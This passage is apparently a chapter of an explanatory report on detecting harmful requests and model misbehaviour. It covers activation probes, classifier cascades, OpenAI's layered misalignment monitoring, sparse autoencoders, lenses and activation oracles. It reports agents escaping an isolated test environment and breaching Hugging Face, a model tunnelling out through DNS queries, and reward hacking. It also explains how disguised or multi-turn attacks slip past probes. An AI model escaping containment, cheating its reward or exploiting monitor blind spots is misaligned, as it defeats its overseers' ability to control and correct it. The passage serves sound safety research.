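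A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 is less useful for most practical purposes than its score suggests. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, for example by blocking a reply. Their probes caught far more at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, but a system can tolerate that rate only if an alarm does no more than trigger a closer look.

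The probe made some odd errors on hand-written test prompts. A message asking whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes, but removing the word "emergency" reversed the result. The probe could also wrongly score prompts as low-stakes if they advocated "responsible money laundering" or put a harmful request after a harmless one, such as a three-day itinerary for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street. The researchers had worked hard to remove telltale words from the training data, but the probe's scores still partly depended on them.

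GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so a high score partly means that the probe agrees with GPT-4o about what counts as "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with each other. Both this agreement and the probe's accuracy were lower on ambiguous datasets.

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably raised its accuracy, and with more, the probe outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. An organisation that wants a probe for its own traffic should therefore expect to label some of that traffic.

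### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because a defender checking a program for holes may type almost the same words as an attacker. The probes also had to work on prompts of very different lengths. The attack examples used to train them were under 10,000 tokens long, but Gemini accepts about a million. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers combined a request with whole software repositories, making prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

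A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%. Both could still recognise an attack, but the harmful request was a tiny fraction of the text. For example, if 100 tokens of harmful text each score +2 and every other token scores −0.1, the mean is +0.11 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.10 in one of 900,000. Learned attention weights help with longer prompts but don't remove the problem. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful text carries 99% of the total weight in the short prompt and 10% in the long one.

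Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution but makes false flags more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack in the tests but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

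The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and then uses the highest window:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. One stray token rarely dominates a window, and a long prompt no longer dilutes a harmful passage.

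| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
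| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory. The sliding-window probe performed almost as well without training on any long prompts, as did a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probes, and the two that the researchers examined both used some form of maximum. The differences between the leading probes are within the margin of error, but they beat the linear probes by more than that margin.

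The two columns of missed attacks in the middle of the table are less encouraging. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a natural part of a story, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's reply was still harmful. The probe missed 42% of these, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. McKenzie and colleagues similarly warn that targeted attacks can mislead linear probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals.

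Kramár and colleagues then paired the probe with a slower classifier in a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompt to a language model otherwise. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. One setting had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar saving with their cascade. Their retrained 8-billion-weight monitor performed as well when it processed only the 40% of conversations with the least certain probe scores as when it processed all of them.

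The findings informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The tests covered only what users send to the model, and the researchers call probes on the model's own output an important next step.

### Why a probe needs a second stage

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a company handles a million interactions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and the 90% is optimistic compared with the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues measured at the same false-alarm rate. A second classifier then reviews the flagged interactions and keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

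| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flags from the probe | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flags left after the second stage | 855 | 200 | 81% |

The general formula for the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}$$

where $q$ is the proportion of interactions that are harmful, $t$ is the proportion of harmful ones that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. With $q$ at one in a thousand, the harmless interactions outnumber the harmful ones so heavily that 1% of them swamps 90% of the harmful ones. The cascade fixes this cheaply, since the second classifier reads 10,890 interactions instead of a million. The company ends up missing 145 harmful interactions: 100 that the probe never flagged and 45 that the second stage discarded.

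The 81% depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If only ten interactions in the million were harmful, the same two stages would leave about nine correct flags and 200 false ones. The second stage may also clear far fewer of the probe's mistakes than assumed, because a text that misleads one detector is likely to confuse another. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the short, harmless cybersecurity questions. If the second stage kept 14% of the false flags instead of 2%, only 38% of the remaining flags would be correct.

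Even a more capable detector can produce mostly false flags when the state it looks for is rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation is harmful. Like a probe, the method reuses computation the model has already done on the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the invented example, a 78% catch rate would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several safeguards.

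Self-assessment requires the model to give an honest written account, which is reasonable when the user is under suspicion. A probe has an advantage when the model itself is under suspicion, because it doesn't require asking the model anything.

### Layered monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a cascade to monitor its own models. In July 2026, agents running on an internal research model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

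By August OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspected activations at every token the model produced and passed concerns to automated investigators. The whole system added an estimated 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

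OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers followed by a human response.

| Layer | What does the work | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A reviewer model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation to test evidence |
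| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs and other records |

The probes in layer 0 err towards flagging too much rather than too little. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect forms of misalignment that it does not already know about.

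A 5% sample will probably miss a single event but can reveal a repeated problem. If the probes overlook a new kind of misbehaviour every time, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of $k$ occurrences is $1 - 0.95^k$. That is 5% for one occurrence, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how many incidents the probes miss. Three confirmed incidents in the sample would suggest about 60 in all unflagged activity.

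Checking the sample can take more work than checking the flagged interactions. In the invented example, 5% of the unflagged interactions is about 49,500, so the second stage would read more than five times as many interactions as before. It would find about five of the 100 harmful ones that the probe missed. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the sample, it would add nearly 1,000 false flags, and the share of flags that are correct would drop from 81% to 42%. Its false-flag rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the 2% is its rate on interactions that had already misled a probe.

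OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive activity straight to the reviewer model without screening it with probes first. This includes reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. The likely explanation is that probes tuned to catch nearly everything would flag so much of this activity that screening it first would save little.

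This affects how far OpenAI's reported successes can be attributed to the probes. In September, a model in a training run used DNS queries, which turn website names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI's later pause of frontier reinforcement learning suggests that this was a frontier run. If so, the reviewer model detected the behavior without a probe.

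OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already studied that behaviour when it improved the monitors.

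Every layer after the probes relies mainly on text and records of actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The base-rate arithmetic does not account for a weakness in this kind of cascade. If a probe detects something in the activations that the written reasoning leaves out, the reviewer sees an unremarkable transcript and may dismiss the flag as a false alarm. The second stage would then discard the cases in which reading activations had added something to reading the text.

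A probe can avoid that problem if the system acts directly on the probe's score. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a companion post about training activation classifiers that help detect and interrupt policy-violating behaviour in real time. But a system that interrupts based on the probe's score alone needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that uses the probe to decide what to review.

### What a probe leaves unanswered

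Someone has to think of a state before anyone can build a probe for it. A company that probed its hiring model only for signs of race and gender would have learned nothing about disability, the attribute for which Wang and colleagues found that alignment lowered the odds of selection. McKenzie and colleagues regard this as a significant practical challenge. They note that builders have to decide which concepts matter and collect training data for each one, and that any concept they overlook becomes a blind spot. OpenAI's random sample partly covers that gap, but it uses another model to read transcripts.

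Detectors can be built without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A probe's usefulness also depends on the kind of property its builder chooses to detect. Whether a conversation is high-stakes, or a prompt asks for an attack, is mostly a fact about the input, and for such properties a probe's advantage is that it takes little compute to run. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from activations.

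States that concern the model's own conduct are better candidates. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes that detect the signal in real time. Labels for such states are harder to get because somebody has to know independently that the model was cheating. Donnelly and colleagues found no internal tool, including probes, that reliably detected evaluation awareness when a model never voiced it.

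Even a probe that is always right about a state can't show that the state affected the decision. In the three-number example, the probe weights the first number by 2 and the third by −1, and ignores the second. If the rest of the model based its answer entirely on the second number, the probe would still sort every text correctly, but nothing it measured would have influenced the answer. Similarly, a probe could correctly predict which software tool an agent is about to use without measuring anything that influenced the choice.

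## Finding states without naming them in advance

A probe detects only a state that its builder thought of. Other tools take any activation and list what it appears to contain, so an investigator may find something nobody suspected. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few of them. A lens turns an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. In 2026 a growing number of researchers argued that an investigator can skip both and study the model's neurons directly.

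### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes superposition, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates with two neurons that represent five concepts. "Dog" is neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, and "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5. If "dog" and "heart" occur together, the model may mistake the combination for "apple". The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once.

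An autoencoder tries to work out which few concepts, added together, would give the activation it receives. First it encodes the activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ belongs to one feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most features can be switched off. Then it rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

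$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights and directions to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the number of active features, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. A count is awkward to train on because it doesn't change smoothly. Some versions therefore penalise the total strength of the features instead, and others keep only the strongest few.

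In a small invented example of the trade-off, the activation is (3, 4.5), $\lambda$ is 1, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features and strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 3, feature 2 at 4.5 | (3, 4.5) | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 3 at 5.4 | (3.24, 4.32) | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Feature 2 at 4.5 | (0, 4.5) | 9 | 10 |

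Training favours the description that uses feature 3 alone, even though it is slightly wrong. The leftover, (−0.24, 0.18), belongs to no feature, so anyone who reads only the features will miss it. If $\lambda$ were 0.05, the exact description with two features would have the lower loss, 0.10 against 0.14. The list of concepts an investigator gets therefore depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$.

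### How a feature gets its label

The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features have numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and have a second language model propose what the passages have in common. They may also show the labeling model the tokens that the feature makes the original model more likely to write.

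Automatic methods can label the same feature differently. Neuronpedia lists a feature from the middle of Qwen3-32B, number 51,913 in a dictionary of about 65,000. One method, using a small Gemini model, labelled it "the impact, the most, the risks". Another, using GPT-5 mini, described it as a detector of very common words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both labels may describe the same pattern, but an investigator who searched for "risk" would find the feature only under the first label, and would probably be misled by it.

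A label that looks precise can also describe a feature only loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that a feature thought to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God at all. Different teams also got different dictionaries from the same model. A label is more trustworthy when other evidence supports it, as when a separate tool's description supported the label for the Russia feature in Claude Opus 4.6.

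### Lenses

The logit lens takes the model's final step, in which the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score (a logit), and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens decodes a model's intermediate activations into lists of tokens. It takes very little compute and needs no labels, because the tokens are already words. But it assumes that every layer stores concepts in the same coordinates, and the lists it produces for earlier layers are uninterpretable.

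The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of coordinates. The researchers measure how a small nudge to an activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would shift the final layer's vector, both at that token and at every later token $t'$. The table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

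$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer, and the lens uses it in place of all the layers that follow:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Suppose a model stores "spider" at a middle layer as the vector (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1). Suppose also that $W_U$ scores "web" by the first number and "spider" by the second. The logit lens scores "web" at 1 and "spider" at 0. The Jacobian lens first multiplies by a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it correctly scores "web" at 0 and "spider" at 1.

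Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt calls for. After averaging, the top-ranked words are those the activation disposes the model to say in general, whether or not it says them this time. When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or had interpreted search results as an attempt to hijack it.

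Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score well on a flawed scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In some alignment tests of other models, it showed "fake" and "fictional". Because these are single words without context, an investigator still has to decide what "fake" refers to, which could be the test, a document in the test, or a character's excuse.

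The lens covers only concepts that correspond to one token, although extensions handle some longer phrases. Its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly predicts the next token. Most importantly, most of what a model represents lies outside the space that the lens covers. When the researchers suppressed that space, the model still produced fluent text and made many automatic inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning. This is a serious limit in the hiring case, because the lens might show nothing if a college name shifts the model's answer through a quick association and never enters its deliberate reasoning.

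Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original averages over all token positions equally, and some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses a different rule for passing influence backwards through the layers, taken from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words at the end. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the old lens without other changes. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, though they present this as an informal, preliminary result.

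### Disappointing results on practical tasks

For several years, sparse autoencoders were the field's main hope for a complete list of a model's concepts. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested them on detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were absent from the detector's training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than a classifier that relied on a few interpretable autoencoder features, although the team had expected such a classifier to hold up better on unfamiliar prompts than one that used the raw activations. The team then cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

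A probe built on features starts at a disadvantage because the autoencoder computes the features from the activation. They cannot contain more information than the activation does, and they usually contain less because the autoencoder rebuilds it imperfectly. Features can help only if they present the information in a form better suited to the task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for settings where they might help in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Autoencoders at first seemed good at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard on a competing method.

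Sam Marks, who co-wrote the study of hiring bias, doubts that such tests measure the quality of a dictionary. He argues that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. The experiment instead tests whether relying on a few concepts makes a classifier more robust. He sees more promise in using autoencoders when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. In one experiment, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and removed the features related to gender, without using labelled examples of gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it looked.

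A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision had rested on more than this one experiment. Several other practical attempts had failed, the successes seemed niche, and the dictionaries had defects, such as missing features. The size of the gap also counted against the dictionaries, since a good set of concepts should at least have come close to a plain probe.

This reply is persuasive about detection, where researchers already know the target and can collect examples, but it doesn't apply to discovery. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the same distinction. It credits autoencoders with finding things in models that researchers had not thought to look for, such as representations of whether the model knows facts about a given person or place. When the target is clear, it recommends building a dataset for it.

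In the post, the team also judged its original goal of reverse-engineering networks completely to be far out of reach, partly because the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 reducing that error for a given number of active features, but could not tell what it had gained by lowering the error without eliminating it. The researchers now choose a practical task first, try the simplest methods, and move to complicated ones only if those fail. One of their examples is Anthropic's effort to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, in which autoencoder features did no better than a vector made from a single pair of prompts.

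Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial shift over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

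The two companies arrived at similar programmes for different reasons. DeepMind's team mainly cited disappointing progress. Lindsey mainly cites demand for the work, because models write out less of their reasoning and incidents such as attacks on real computer systems have to be investigated, often by asking what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Neither shift means that the old goal is unattainable. DeepMind's team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with time, and an essay published between the two announcements argued that it would be much easier than almost anyone thought.

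### Reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that the case for learned dictionaries, which he had helped to make, began with a misreading. The most famous example used to make that case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. He argues that a neuron that seems to have several unrelated jobs usually has one job that has branched out. For example, a neuron in a language model that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

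His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and concern neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation taken separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

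Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, calls the essay a solid contribution but objects that nobody has seen an "apples-to-apples" rise from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures differ in almost everything that matters:

| What researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons interpretable to an automated method, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Neurons with one main meaning, sample of 500, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | about 70% |
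| Neuron poles with one main job, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | about 90% |

The middle row, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, at least holds the model fixed. With 500 neurons, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the rise. Better tools probably explain part of it. The rest comes from how one meaning is defined, and Cammarata warns that the figure depends on that definition and on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings.

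The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at examples, because a person who tries long enough can often find a description that covers them all. "V shapes" could be a discovery about the neuron or a clever summary of unrelated examples. A description that predicts new cases is better evidence, and Cammarata's colleagues tested for this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, then gave only the descriptions to a second model. The second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description alone. At high activations, this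 repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also acknowledge that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have unrelated jobs.

They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found earlier that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. In the Qwen model, a 2.9% rise means keeping 320 neurons per layer. A model with 50 such layers would use 16,000 neurons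 for each token of a résumé, and people would need software to read them all, however clear each one was.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a related view by studying what a neuron does instead of what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read these vectors with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. The claim that a neuron usually contributes one concept at a time is narrower than Cammarata's and better supported, because it does not require a single description for everything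 the neuron responds to. In a second paper, they report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

If neurons can do the work of learned features, investigators can study the model's own parts without training a dictionary or introducing reconstruction error. However, these neurons are in the feed-forward layers, and attention also carries information towards the answer. Nanda also argues that knowing what each neuron means separately does not reveal what a combination of them means, a problem that applies to any dictionary. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

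### Why silence is weak evidence

An investigator can learn something from a feature that appears, although its label may be wrong, but much less from one that does not, because a state can be present without being detected. The dictionary may have no feature for the state, or may have one that fires on only some of the relevant cases, a defect researchers call low sensitivity. The state may also be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A lens may miss a state that does not correspond to a single word or that lies outside the space of things the model is ready to say.

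Let $p$ be the chance, before any reading, that a state is present. Let $c$ be the chance that the tool has a feature for that state at all, $s$ the chance that this feature becomes active when the state is present, and $a$ the chance of a false alarm. If nothing appears, the chance that the state is present anyway is

$$\frac{p\,(1-cs)}{p\,(1-cs) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model recognised a test. The probability that the dictionary has a suitable feature is $c = 50\%$, the probability that this feature is active in a real case is $s = 60\%$, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If the feature appears, the chance that the model recognised the test rises from 20% to 88%. If it does not appear, the chance falls only to 15%. If $c$ and $s$ were both close to 1, with a product of 95%, the feature's absence would lower the chance to about 1%. How much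 an investigator can learn from the feature's absence therefore depends on the tool's catch rate, $cs$, which investigators seldom know.

Some researchers suspect that the gaps are large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, as saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says it would not be surprising if the Jacobian lens failed to help in any given investigation, and that practically no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to help every time. The same review says that the lens and its successors could become a standard tool for auditors with some further development, and that they have the advantage of being easier to make than autoencoders. Both judgements can be right, because a tool that often finds nothing can still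 give an auditor a good lead.

Researchers can estimate a tool's catch rate for states they know how to produce. For instance, they can train a model to have a hidden goal and count how often the tool detects it. They cannot run this test for states nobody has thought of, which are the states the tools in this section are most useful for finding. An auditor who finds nothing unexpected in a list of features can therefore report which known states the tool would probably have caught, but cannot estimate a catch rate for unknown ones.

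## Translating activations into plain language

The Jacobian lens gives an investigator single words, but sentences would be more useful. Two kinds of tool produce sentences, and researchers make both by retraining a copy of a language model to accept activations as input. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. One model writes the description, and a second model tests it by trying to rebuild the activation from the words.

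### Activation oracles

The prompt for an oracle contains a question and some blanks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wrote prompts that give a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. While the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds one recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder, just after the second layer:

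$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the formula rescales $v$ to (0, 5) and adds it to $h$, so the oracle continues from (3, 9). Because the formula rescales every activation to the length of $h$, one oracle can take activations from several layers.

An oracle learns from questions that have known answers. Some of the training questions asked about instructions that a chatbot had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. In another task, which needs no labels, the oracle receives the activations for a stretch of text and must write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after it. A million examples were enough, and training took 10 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, for a model with 8 billion weights. The oracles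 could then answer questions about retrained versions of the same model, and sometimes recovered facts that retraining had added and that no prompt mentioned.

The wording of a question affects an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles at Anthropic and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced an open question about why the assistant had answered as it did with a leading one about whether ethical concern had motivated the answer. The oracles also made confident errors. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

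Some apparent failures of activation oracles come from how their answers are scored. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, this resulted in 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But the oracle's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" separated the same cases with an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had detected a signal that didn't show in its one-word answers.

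Checking whether several sampled answers agree also helps. In a test with models that kept a secret word, an oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and discard about 283 right answers, along with nearly all the wrong ones.

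The same researchers rebuilt the training data to prevent a shortcut called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and uses it to answer. They had a language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half, and they gave the oracle activations only from the first. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark, where guessing earns zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracles still often produce made-up information. Bauer and colleagues recommend them for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but add that reading the written reasoning often gives the same insight.

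### How a natural language autoencoder works

The wording of a question can lead an oracle to a false answer. If an investigator asks whether a model took its user to be Russian, the oracle may just give a plausible reply based on the word "Russian". Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, remove that cue. Like a sparse autoencoder, they encode the activation and then rebuild it from the code, but their code is a few short paragraphs of English.

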